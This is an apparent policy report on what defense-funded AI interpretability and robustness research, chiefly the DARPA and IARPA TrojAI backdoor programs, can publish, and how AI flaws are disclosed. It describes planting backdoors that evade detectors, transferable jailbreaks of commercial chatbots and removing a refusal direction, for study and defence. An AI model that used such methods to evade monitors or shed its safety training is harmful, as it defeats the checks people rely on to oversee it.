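These counts show that collaboration with defense-linked institutions was common, but not how much China's military gained from it. Anyone could read the papers, so the committee's better argument is that collaborators also exchange what papers leave out, including unpublished code, failed attempts and practical skill. In robustness research, that could include the tricks that make an attack on a camera work outdoors. The cases of concealment are a good reason to require disclosure, since nobody can assess a tie they don't know about.

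Research associations have objected mainly to broad restrictions, not to security reviews as such. In a December 2023 letter to the Pentagon, the American Physical Society (2023) supported the department's "thoughtful approach" to judging proposals by their risks. McKenzie reports that research organizations expect NSF's proposal to complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. After the August order, experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) said a "steady erosion" of research ties was harming both the United States and China.

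The associations have the stronger argument for AI safety research on open models. The findings will be public anyway, and the United States benefits if Chinese developers also learn to detect poisoned training data. But the ban on funded collaboration applies equally to a study of backdoors with Fudan computer scientists and to work on missile guidance, unless the assistant secretary grants a waiver. Under the older system of reviewing particular ties, the Pentagon could distinguish between the two and could also refuse a partner likely to pass on unpublished attack methods.

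## What defense-funded AI safety programs have published

Three finished US programs on AI safety published a great deal of their work, including papers, software, datasets and thousands of deliberately sabotaged models. DARPA ran Explainable AI, on interpretability, and GARD, on robustness. IARPA ran TrojAI, on hidden backdoors. The published work relies heavily on public or invented material instead of fielded weapons, which probably explains much of this openness.

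### Explainable AI and GARD

DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the open-source toolkit that grew out of it. Teams from universities and companies built models that could explain their decisions, studied the psychology of explanation, and tried the results on data analysis and autonomous systems. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha) described the program's aims in an open journal while it was still running. Even DARPA's own slides needed clearance, and the briefing *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) is marked "Approved for public release: distribution unlimited", the wording of distribution statement A.

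XAITK lists more than 30 contributions from the program, including code, datasets, demonstrations, papers and technical reports. One is a system that detects image classifiers poisoned with a backdoor. Another explains the choices of AI agents that play the video game StarCraft II. Kitware, the software company that develops XAITK, wanted to gather the program's results in one public repository. Contributors chose their own licenses, so anyone reusing an item has to check its terms first.

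For GARD, DARPA (2021) announced a public release in December 2021, while the research was still going on. DARPA's *GARD* page describes four resources:

- Armory, a testbed in which researchers can attack different defenses under the same repeatable conditions.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software package for evaluating and defending models.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object-detection software in the real world.
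- A self-study collection from Google Research with "test dummies", each of which represents a common idea for building a defense.

Bruce Draper, who managed the program, gave MeriTalk the usual scientific argument for openness, citing cryptographers, whose methods improved because they let anyone try to break them. In 1977, though, an employee of the National Security Agency, which is also a defense agency, had warned cryptographers about publishing.

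The GARD dataset APRICOT and the SABER program both deal with physical patterns that mislead a camera. DARPA advertised APRICOT to the whole research community, but it expects SABER teams to get its approval before releasing anything. The technique is publicly known, so the difference in treatment comes from SABER's military targets.

Teams in DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)* program released model weights as well as papers. Intel Labs and Georgia Tech posted the source code of their defense, tools for collecting data in the driving simulator CARLA, and the weights of their models. They acknowledge DARPA "Contract No. HR001119S0026", but that is the number of the GARD solicitation. DARPA could use any of the four award instruments under it, so the acknowledgment doesn't show what kind of agreement the team had. This is a problem for anyone using acknowledgments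 to work out which type of award leads to the most publication.

The military adopted some of these tools without closing the public versions. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA had given some GARD tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office as the program wound down. *Armory-library*, a free package based on the GARD work, is still available to general users. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes XAITK's move into the same office's program for testing AI, and that toolkit also remains open source. An office can still run a public tool on its own systems without publishing the results.

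### What TrojAI found

TrojAI has the best-documented record of the three. IARPA announced it in 2019, started the research in 2020, and extended it in 2022 from detecting backdoors to removing them. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) list 127 publications but warn that the list is not exhaustive and may omit doctoral dissertations, for example. Three were still awaiting submission or review, and the others date from 2020 to 2025, with 35 each in 2023 and 2024.

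The total overstates the amount of work on backdoors because it includes a good deal of general mathematics, such as papers on approximating large matrices and on recurrent neural networks, which sponsors would have little reason to restrict. It is still a large output for a program meant to protect the intelligence agencies' own AI.

The teams settled on two main ways to find a backdoor. Weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and when the team had other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backward to reconstruct the input that sets off the hidden behavior. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Methods of both kinds have been published openly. One is PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method for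 language models that a team led from Purdue University presented at a major security conference in 2022.

IARPA also published the program's failures. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis" because there are too many possible text inputs to search and the newer triggers can be as subtle as an abstract concept. They report that nobody can remove a backdoor and be certain the model is clean. Detectors also confused backdoors with ordinary mistakes and with "natural trojans", false shortcuts a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. An adversary could find this list of weaknesses as useful as a description of an attack.

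Three studies by the program's evaluation teams, all in the final report, give a better idea of how specific the published findings are.

#### Probing a language model for hidden behavior

The first is an interpretability study that used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to detect when a backdoored language model was carrying out its hidden behavior. The team measured the probes by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For each backdoor, the team took the best probe from any layer of the model. These probes had an average score of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

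A probe can score well here by detecting the trigger phrase rather than the behavior. The team therefore repeated the experiment with a false trigger in the clean text. The best scores hardly changed, but probes on the model's input layer now did no better than guessing, as expected if they had relied on the phrase. For almost all the probes, performance leveled off after the fourth layer, which suggests that the model's early layers determine whether the hidden behavior occurs.

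How the evaluators planted the backdoor mattered more than anything else they varied. The best probes averaged 0.998 when the training examples put the unwanted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response came at a random later point. Defenders and attackers can both learn from this which backdoors are harder to detect, and defenders can see where more work is needed.

#### Backdoors that work only some of the time

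A team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center, tested a weakness in the detectors using backdoors that work only some of the time. Most TrojAI models had backdoors that worked nearly every time, but a less reliable one might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

On question-answering models, most detectors did almost as well as before, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. On large language models, the four best detectors had perfect scores on the original test, but their performance varied widely on 12 models with less reliable backdoors and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

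This section of the final report has the fullest funding statement. The Pentagon paid for the work under procurement contract FA8702-15-D-0002. The statement includes the number DM 25-0204, a license for noncommercial public reuse, and a disclaimer that the findings are not an official government position. A Pentagon contractor therefore published evidence about how to get past detectors that the government had paid for, but the detectors were research prototypes, and the team did not test them on any system in use.

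The statement is dated 2025, and the final report is dated January 23, 2026, at least three weeks later. Compiling about 400 pages from many organizations would explain the gap, even if no sponsor delayed the report.

#### Making a trigger recognizable

Trigger inversion often produces a smear of colors that a person can't interpret. For the third study, evaluators built a system called FEUD that reconstructs the trigger, uses an AI model to describe it in words, and has an image generator redraw it more clearly. They entered it in a 2024 competition whose organizers had put 16 backdoors into one image classifier. The organizers showed the recovered triggers to 100 people, who had to pick the right answer from eight options.

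FEUD had the second-best average. 'Clownfish' was the correct choice for one trigger, and 92% of people chose it, while 85% chose correctly for a fork. FEUD failed on textures, with only 5% recognizing elephant skin, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The team had designed FEUD mainly for triggers that look like a patch stuck on the image, and most competitors also did badly on textures.

### Attacks that reached print

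Judging by their titles, about two dozen of the 127 TrojAI publications present new attacks on AI models. The attacks include backdoors for language models that read medical records, for models that combine images and text, and for software that searches computer code. One 2025 paper is about a more efficient automated search for jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to ignore its safety training. Several of the attack papers appeared at leading security conferences, where reviewers expect authors to show that an attack works.

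The clearest case is *Gradient Shaping*, which Rui Zhu and colleagues presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2024. Zhu was on TrojAI's team at Indiana University Bloomington. The method makes a backdoor harder to reverse-engineer, and reverse engineering was the general approach that worked best for TrojAI in finding backdoors. A sponsor that wanted to hold back dangerous robustness research would have had an obvious reason to hold back this paper first.

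The year before, Zhu and several of the same colleagues had published Selective Amnesia, a backdoor-suppression method that Reese and colleagues single out as promising. It is normal for security researchers to work on both attacks and defenses, since knowing how to defeat a detector helps them build a better one.

The program's evaluators also released an open-source software framework for embedding trojans in deep-learning models, which Kiran Karra, Chace Ashcraft and Neil Fendley described in 2020. Researchers needed it because they can't test a detector without backdoored models. The framework could also save an attacker some effort, but probably not much, because academics were already publishing ways to plant backdoors before the program began.

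None of these publications required revealing a secret about a particular government system. TrojAI's evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built their test models from material anyone could have used. For the first round, they pasted invented traffic signs onto pictures of roads. For a later one, described in NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, they trained backdoors into openly released language models from Meta and Google. The intelligence agencies could learn which methods work without exposing anything of their own, and the results could be published from the start.

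### Test sets kept private

TrojAI withheld data while it was running, but for a scientific reason. For most rounds, NIST divided the models into three sets. Teams received the training set, with each model labeled to show whether it had a backdoor. NIST kept the test set private during the round, ran the teams' software on it using machines with no internet connection, and returned the scores. A third "holdout" set served as a final check.

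Reese and colleagues explain that they did not share the test models directly, because people could have examined them by hand, when the aim was an automatic detector, and might have picked up clues about the backdoors from the inputs and outputs.

The holdout set protected against a subtler problem. A team that submits many versions and keeps the one with the best score can end up with a detector that suits those particular test models and no others. The first round shows how the check worked. NIST scored teams by cross-entropy loss:

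L = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of models, y is 1 if a model has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the detector's estimate of the probability that it does. A detector that always outputs 50% scores ln 2, or about 0.693. NIST set the passing mark at half of that, 0.3465. A detector that always gives the correct answer a probability of about 71% would just reach it.

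Four teams passed on the test set, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). Two of them passed again on the holdout set, with best scores of 0.225 and 0.281. The other two scored 0.399 and 0.414 and would have failed. The holdout set was small enough that they could have fallen short by chance, but overfitting was a constant problem in later rounds.

In the same notice, on August 3, 2020, NIST announced that it would publish both private sets now that the round was over. It expected this to take at least a week and offered earlier access by email. The round's page, *image-classification-jun2020*, now links to all three sets. It also lists errors, including two test models that NIST had labeled as poisoned although they contained no trigger. Researchers who download the data can exclude those models.

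The language-model rounds followed the same pattern. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* records list the test set for the October 2024 removal round as "available". NIST also has a public record for the test set of that month's detection round, and lists a holdout set from a 2022 object-detection round as available. The pages for the first round and the removal round still have an old sentence that calls the test set "not available for download", next to a link for downloading it. A count of withheld datasets based on searching for that phrase would wrongly include these two.

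NIST made 19,264 models for the official rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The full set takes up 3,258.6 gigabytes, and its largest model has 9 billion parameters. NIST has also released leftover models and warns that some may be poorly trained. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 of these leftovers. The Carnegie Mellon team found the less reliable backdoors for its study among models that NIST had left out of the official sets.

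Outside researchers who ask for data don't get it while it is being kept secret, whether to protect a benchmark or for security reasons, but the two kinds of secrecy would end under different conditions.

| Material | Reason for holding it back | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Test and holdout models from TrojAI's first round | To keep the test fair | Public |
| Test models for the October 2024 removal round | To keep the test fair | Public |
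| Four secret triggers in the 2024 competition | To keep the test fair | Public: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant |
| Results from SABER | To protect information about military performance | DARPA expects to approve each release |

A test set no longer needs to be secret once the test is over, but a drone's failure rate stays sensitive for as long as the drone flies, and perhaps longer if its successor uses the same software. A team that joins a defense-funded benchmark should therefore ask when the private data will be released. If the sponsor can't name a date or an event that would trigger release, it may be withholding the data for security reasons rather than to protect the test.

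### Programs with little to show in public

SABER has no public collection of papers, code or data comparable to GARD's. Its terms make this unsurprising, but it is weak evidence that DARPA has blocked any publications, because the program is young and its teams may have had little finished work to submit. AI Forge is even newer.

For a fair comparison, the programs should be the same age. DARPA issued the GARD solicitation in 2019 and announced the release of the main tools in December 2021. If SABER has published nothing of general use by the end of 2027, its restrictions will be a much more likely explanation than its age. Papers on general methods would be the best sign.

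The three older programs may also give too favorable a picture of defense funding as a whole, because they were designed to be unusually public. Reese and colleagues describe openness as part of IARPA's strategy, with public datasets and a public leaderboard. Even so, they got less involvement from outside researchers than they had hoped for. A company that tests a targeting system under a 6.3 contract has no leaderboard and may never have intended to write a paper.

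Within TrojAI, too, researchers published at very different rates. Michael Mahoney of ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley, is named on at least 19 of the 127 publications, while Rauf Izmailov of Peraton, a national security contractor, is named on six. This difference could exist without any publication restrictions, since academics need papers for their careers, a contractor may get more credit for working software, and many of Mahoney's papers are on general mathematics. But it means that a search of the published literature will mostly find university-style research, including work done under grants, and miss much of what companies do with defense money.

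Searching acknowledgments has a similar bias. DARPA requires a disclaimer on material its performers release publicly but makes an exception for articles in peer-reviewed journals. A paper without a release statement may have been exempt from review or may have passed review without mentioning it. The few papers with such a statement show only that someone approved their release.

A paper that a sponsor blocks normally leaves no public trace, which is the largest gap in the published record. There is no well-known case of a blocked paper from Explainable AI, GARD or TrojAI, but researchers might be unable to discuss one. The record can therefore show that a kind of result is publishable, but not how often sponsors refuse publication. Finding that out would require the number of papers submitted to offices such as DARPA's Public Release Center, how many the reviewers approved, changed or refused,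 and how long each decision took. DARPA could release those totals without disclosing anything about the papers.

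## Which interpretability and robustness findings could be published

Usually, a university lab with defense funding can publish what it learns about openly released models as soon as it likes, but can publish almost nothing about how a particular weapon fails. Most of the difficult decisions are about results between these extremes. The five invented results below all come from the lab with the Canadian postdoc and the Chinese doctoral student.

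The lab asks the same six questions about each result. The causal account, the attack and the model weights come from AI Forge subcontracts, which are assumed here to have no approval clause. The detector comes from a 6.2 (applied research) contract that also pays for a trial on controlled images. The drone failure comes from an award made under SABER's terms.

| Question | Causal account | Attack on commercial models | Backdoor detector | Model weights | Drone failure |
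|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it fundamental research? | Yes | Yes | Method yes, trial no | Yes | No |
| Did controlled information go in? | No | No | Only in the trial | No | Yes |
| Does a clause require approval? | No | No | Only for the trial | No | Yes |
| Does a CUI category fit? | No | Probably not | Only for the trial results | No | Yes, unless the result is classified |
| Do export controls apply? | Exempt | Paper exempt, withheld code not | Method exempt, images and trial results may not be | Exempt if the lab intends to publish | Yes, probably ITAR |
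| Who may co-author? | Whole team | Whole team | Whole team, for the method | Whole team | Only people allowed to see the data |

### An explanation of one behavior in an open model

Suppose the lab wants to know why an openly released language model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The lab finds a few features that become active when the user sounds annoyed. When it suppresses them, the model keeps its correct answer 80% of the time instead of 35%.

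The lab can post the paper, the code and the list of features as soon as they are ready, because it used only public material and no CUI category covers a public model's reaction to annoyed users. The Chinese student can be first author if the government has approved the student's place on the project. A colleague at Fudan University could not be an author, because of the ban on funded collaboration with listed institutions.

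This is close to the work DARPA describes in its AI Forge agenda, which calls for causal methods to move from "academic proofs-of-concept" to tools that help operators predict and audit models in "mission-critical settings". Restrictions are likely to start at that later stage. If an intelligence agency has adapted the same open model for its analysts, an experiment on the agency's copy could show how to make a government system change its answers. The original paper would stay public, but the lab would need a separate decision on whether it could publish the new experiment.

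GovSignals tells applicants that the first AI Forge round supports cloud computing, not self-hosted machines, and asks them to estimate the computing or model credits they need. To trace features, the lab needs to budget for cloud computers on which it can run an open model itself, because credits for a commercial model normally give access only to its answers.

### An attack that works on several commercial models

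In the second case, the lab uses open models to develop a way of wording forbidden requests, then finds that it also works on four companies' commercial models. Andy Zou and colleagues published a similar result in 2023, using open models to compute strings of text that also got ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to answer harmful requests. They told the companies before publishing and released their code.

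Government rules would let the lab publish immediately. The main uncertainty is the CUI category for vulnerabilities in information systems, since the military may use the models the lab tests. The lab can reduce this risk by testing only the ordinary commercial versions and asking for a subcontract that excludes findings about those versions from CUI. If the lab keeps the working attack code private, the code becomes subject to the EAR, though the team could usually share it internally without a license.

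Publication is delayed because the companies should hear about the flaw before the public does. A wait of weeks or a few months is reasonable.

Under SABER's terms, the lab would need DARPA's permission to publish even the general attack. Without those terms, the lab could still publish the general attack if the sponsor asked for a version adapted to a particular military chatbot, but it would be wise to leave the adaptation to the sponsor's own staff.

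### A backdoor detector tested on military images

The lab's detector finds 94 of 100 backdoored models trained on public photographs. Under the contract, the lab also receives thermal images from an Army drone, and the Army has marked these images as controlled unclassified information (CUI). When the lab trains 100 backdoored models on them, the detector finds only 61.

The lab can publish the figure of 94. It needs approval to release the figure of 61, which measures performance on military thermal images, because that figure suggests how easily someone could tamper with the drone's software without the Army noticing. The lab may get permission to share it only with other defense contractors. Leaving out the number does not remove the need for approval, because the sentence "performance falls sharply on military thermal images" reveals most of the same information.

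How soon the lab can publish depends on the order of the work. If the lab posts its paper and code before it opens the thermal images, nobody can reasonably claim that the method contains controlled information. If it first adjusts the detector to work better on those images, the published settings may reflect information from the images, and the contracting officer has a good reason to review the whole paper. A project that mixes the two tasks could also lose the 7000 clause's exception for fundamental research.

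The Chinese student can co-author the paper on the method but may be unable to see the images. That is awkward if the student designed the detector and is the person most likely to know why it missed 39 models.

The lab could publish everything if it used public thermal images instead, or if the Army lifted the marking. AI Forge teams face a similar choice with any restricted data. According to GovSignals, the program handles data-use agreements during the pitch and proposal phase, so that is the time to settle what a team may report about a dataset.

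### The weights of a model trained in the project

The lab trains a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, using a method meant to resist poisoned documents. It wants to release the weights under a permissive license, as AI Forge encourages, and can do so when the paper comes out. It should check everything first, because it can't recall the weights once others have downloaded them.

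A special export control on weights is unlikely to be the problem. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six computing operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²² operations

The 2025 control on model weights, which the government never enforced, started at 10²⁶ operations, about 2,400 times as many as the lab's model used. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the control excluded closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even above the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" from its security conditions for approved data centers. Even if the government revived the old rule, it probably wouldn't affect the lab's model.

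The training data and base model are more likely to restrict what a lab can publish. If the lab trained on the Army's thermal images, it would need the sponsor's written answer on whether it could release the weights before doing so. If it started from someone else's open model, that model's license would still apply. AI Forge applicants have to disclose existing intellectual property they bring to a project, including anything under a non-permissive license. A model trained to recognize vehicles for a particular military drone could come under ITAR, and posting it online would not be a legally safe way to make it public.

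NIST published thousands of deliberately backdoored models for TrojAI, even though their weights may look more dangerous than the lab's model. A backdoored model could do harm if someone mistook it for a clean one, so the lab should label such a release clearly.

### A failure in a drone already in service

Team members with SECRET clearances find that a certain arrangement of reflective tape strips cuts the share of trucks a drone detects from 90% to 20%. They can't publish the drone's name, the arrangement or the numbers without approval, which they are unlikely to get while the drone is in use. The Canadian postdoc and the Chinese student could not have worked on this task.

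A finding may also be classified. In the SABER solicitation, DARPA tells proposers to mark material that needs a classification ruling "CLASSIFICATION DETERMINATION PENDING" and to protect it at the level they recommend. A team that is unsure whether a new finding is classified should take the same care.

Other military programs may still learn about the tape even if the public does not, because SABER's government team collects lessons from the exercises and passes them on to help bring the technology into use. After the Pentagon fixes or retires the drone, the research team can ask again to publish the finding, though a newer model may have the same flaw.

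The failure may reflect a general result. Perhaps the tape works because many detectors rely too heavily on a vehicle's outline. If another group shows this with open models and public photographs, it has an ordinary robustness paper. The SABER team could also repeat the experiment that way, and although it would still need DARPA's approval, it would have a good argument for getting it.

If the drone is on public sale and a university buys and tests one with its own money, the failure would not be CUI, though export controls could still apply.

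### Where a method ends and a system's weakness begins

A useful test is whether a stranger could reproduce the claim using only public material. The claim that reflective strips can confuse vehicle detectors passes this test, but the claim that a specific arrangement of strips hides a truck from a particular drone fails, because reproducing it would require access to that drone.

The test fails when a general method has only one important target. A paper on fooling software that reads an unusual kind of radar image might use only simulated data, yet everyone in the field may know which aircraft carries that radar. The test is also of little use for commercial models. A university can test a popular chatbot through its public website, so a finding about a flaw in it passes the test even if soldiers use the same chatbot.

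Researchers who study commercial systems sometimes make the same distinction. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they could extract part of a commercial language model through its public interface and learn its hidden dimension, a measure of its internal width. They published the method and the hidden dimensions of two older OpenAI models, but withheld the hidden dimension of a newer one at OpenAI's request. Readers could still check the method on the older models.

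A project can also be split so that part of it can be published. DARPA asked SABER teams with classified material to put as much of their proposal as possible in an unclassified part and only the classified information in a separate part. The lab could publish the detector's method under one agreement and handle the thermal images under another.

This becomes harder when the sponsor wants improvements. If the sponsor tells the lab that the detector fails on images taken at dusk, and the lab's next paper is about dusk, the choice of topic hints at the drone's weakness. The lab could instead test the detector on public images in fog, glare, rain and low light, and publish all the results. It could also leave drone-specific changes to the sponsor's engineers.

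Splitting the results can also mislead readers. They would see that the detector found 94 of 100 backdoors but not the lower figure of 61 from the sponsor's trial, so they might trust the detector too much. If the authors know the lower figure, they are publishing a success while hiding a failure. It is better for the sponsor to keep the trial results from them, and for the paper to state that the authors tested only models trained on public photographs.

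### When a company supplies the model

A company can restrict research that the Pentagon would not. AI Forge makes this more likely because it brings university teams together with leading AI companies. DARPA tells those companies that the program will let them help shape how people verify the next generation of AI systems. A company may then be a partner in a project that reveals flaws in its own products.

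Companies' ordinary terms of service often forbid users to bypass safety measures, reverse-engineer a model, or train a competing model on its answers. Read literally, these terms forbid both the lab's attack and attempts to work out a model's internal structure from its answers. They may also forbid the training of the lab's own model. Companies don't always enforce these terms against researchers, but a lab can lose months of work if a company closes the lab's account.

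In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who study safety in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Such a promise would help the lab more than informal tolerance, which a company can withdraw after seeing the results.

Some studies need special access, such as to a model's weights or a version without safety filters. The company providing this access will probably want a confidentiality agreement. It can reasonably ask to see a draft and remove its trade secrets, but a right to approve the conclusions would be a serious restriction and could end the fundamental-research exemption.

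Even a review for trade secrets may be a problem if the reviewing company lends a model but doesn't fund the research. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows such a review by "a sponsor of research", and the company may not count as one. Before signing, the lab should ask its export office whether providing free access makes the company a sponsor, or agree with the company that it may comment on the paper but not block it.

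The company might let the lab describe the findings of an interpretability study but not release the features or the weights. Outside researchers would then have to take much of the paper on trust. Repeating the main experiment on an open model would give them a result they could check, although the same explanation may not hold for both models.

### Whether researchers should hold results back

A lab may decide not to publish even when it is free to, for example because it worries that interpretability research will help companies build more capable models faster than anyone learns to make them safe. There is some evidence that this can happen. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published work on how language models continue patterns from earlier in a text. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on this work to find what a rival type of model lacked, and designed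 a better version.

The other worry is misuse. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that a single direction in each model's internal activity largely controlled whether it refused a request. When they removed that direction, the models answered harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities. DARPA lists "activation steering", which also changes a model's internal activity, as a possible way to correct an agent while it is running. So a better understanding of refusal could help someone control a model or remove its safety training.

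In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a compromise in which interpretability researchers would first show work with a high potential to advance capabilities to a small number of trusted people, and publish the rest widely. This depends on recognizing such work in advance, which is hard. For example, few people reading about how models continue patterns would have predicted that this research would lead to a new model design.

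The usual argument against secrecy is that it leaves defenders worse off. They can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, and outside researchers can't find mistakes in work they haven't seen. For example, *The Attacker Moves Second* reports attacks that bypassed twelve published defenses. Attackers may also already have the information being withheld.

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 supports that last point. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's filters and got it to write code to exploit a software vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested, including less capable ones, could produce the same exploit. If so, keeping the technique secret would have protected very little.

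Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. However, Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, saw Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents (quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Much of the disagreement over publication is about whether defenders can use a finding before attackers do. A company can change a model that runs on its own servers, so a short delay before publication favors defenders. Nobody can repair every downloaded copy of an open model, so a delay protects people only while the finding stays secret, though it may give developers time to improve their next release.

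Delaying publication does even less to address concerns about capabilities, because nobody is using the time to work on a fix. Withholding an interpretability result makes sense only if it is important enough to change how companies build models, and few are that important. Labs should normally publish interpretability work, and hold back working attacks until the affected companies have had time to respond.

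Defense funding makes it harder for researchers to withhold a result from the people they may be worried about. The sponsor normally receives a project's deliverables whether or not they are published, and DARPA wants AI Forge participants, who include AI companies, to share each project's intellectual property. A researcher who wants to keep a finding from companies that could use it to build stronger models should probably not make it an AI Forge deliverable.

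The Hobbhahn and Chan approach can also raise an export-control question, because a draft the lab sends to trusted colleagues abroad is exempt only if the lab intends to publish it later.

### How researchers disclose AI flaws

In ordinary software security, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a fixed time to repair it, often 90 days, and then publishes. A common scoring system helps both sides judge how urgent the flaw is.

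AI flaws fit this system badly. One attack may work on several companies' models, and each company may be able to block some versions of it but not all. Anthropic says the industry also has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. It distinguishes three degrees:

- A minor jailbreak gets a response that the safeguards would have blocked only as a precaution.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior.
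- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Anthropic is drafting a scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The system would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone else could obtain it. The lab's attack would probably score high for breadth if it worked on many kinds of request. Its capability score would depend on what the models could do once they stopped refusing.

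Publication raises the last score because it makes the technique easier to obtain. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, suggests a similar set of ratings but distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a prompt that anyone can copy. The lab can apply that distinction in its paper by explaining why the attack works and how often, but leaving out the exact wording that succeeds on models still in use.

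In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding than before. Anthropic was under unusual pressure because both of its newest models were offline, so other companies may take longer to fix a flaw.

Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The announcement gives no date after which they may publish. A lab should therefore propose a publication date when it sends the report, and check the program's terms for any confidentiality requirements.

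A report to a company may also reach the government. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for testing. That could help agencies protect their own systems, but researchers have now seen a worldwide shutdown follow one report.

CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and "authorize public disclosure". The testing would be valuable, because a university lab can't easily check every model. The authorization is harder to defend because, if it were compulsory, everyone who studies jailbreaks would need approval to publish, including researchers with no federal money. CNAS does not explain what would happen if the agencies refused authorization.

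Even if the review is voluntary, the export-control exemption could be in doubt while the lab waits for it, which matters if foreign members of the lab are still working on unpublished attack code.

The lab can avoid this by giving notice instead of asking permission. It could send the full attack to all four companies on the same day, with a copy to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and tell them it will publish in 90 days. If one company still had no fix by then, the lab could publish the method but leave out the prompts that work on that company's model.
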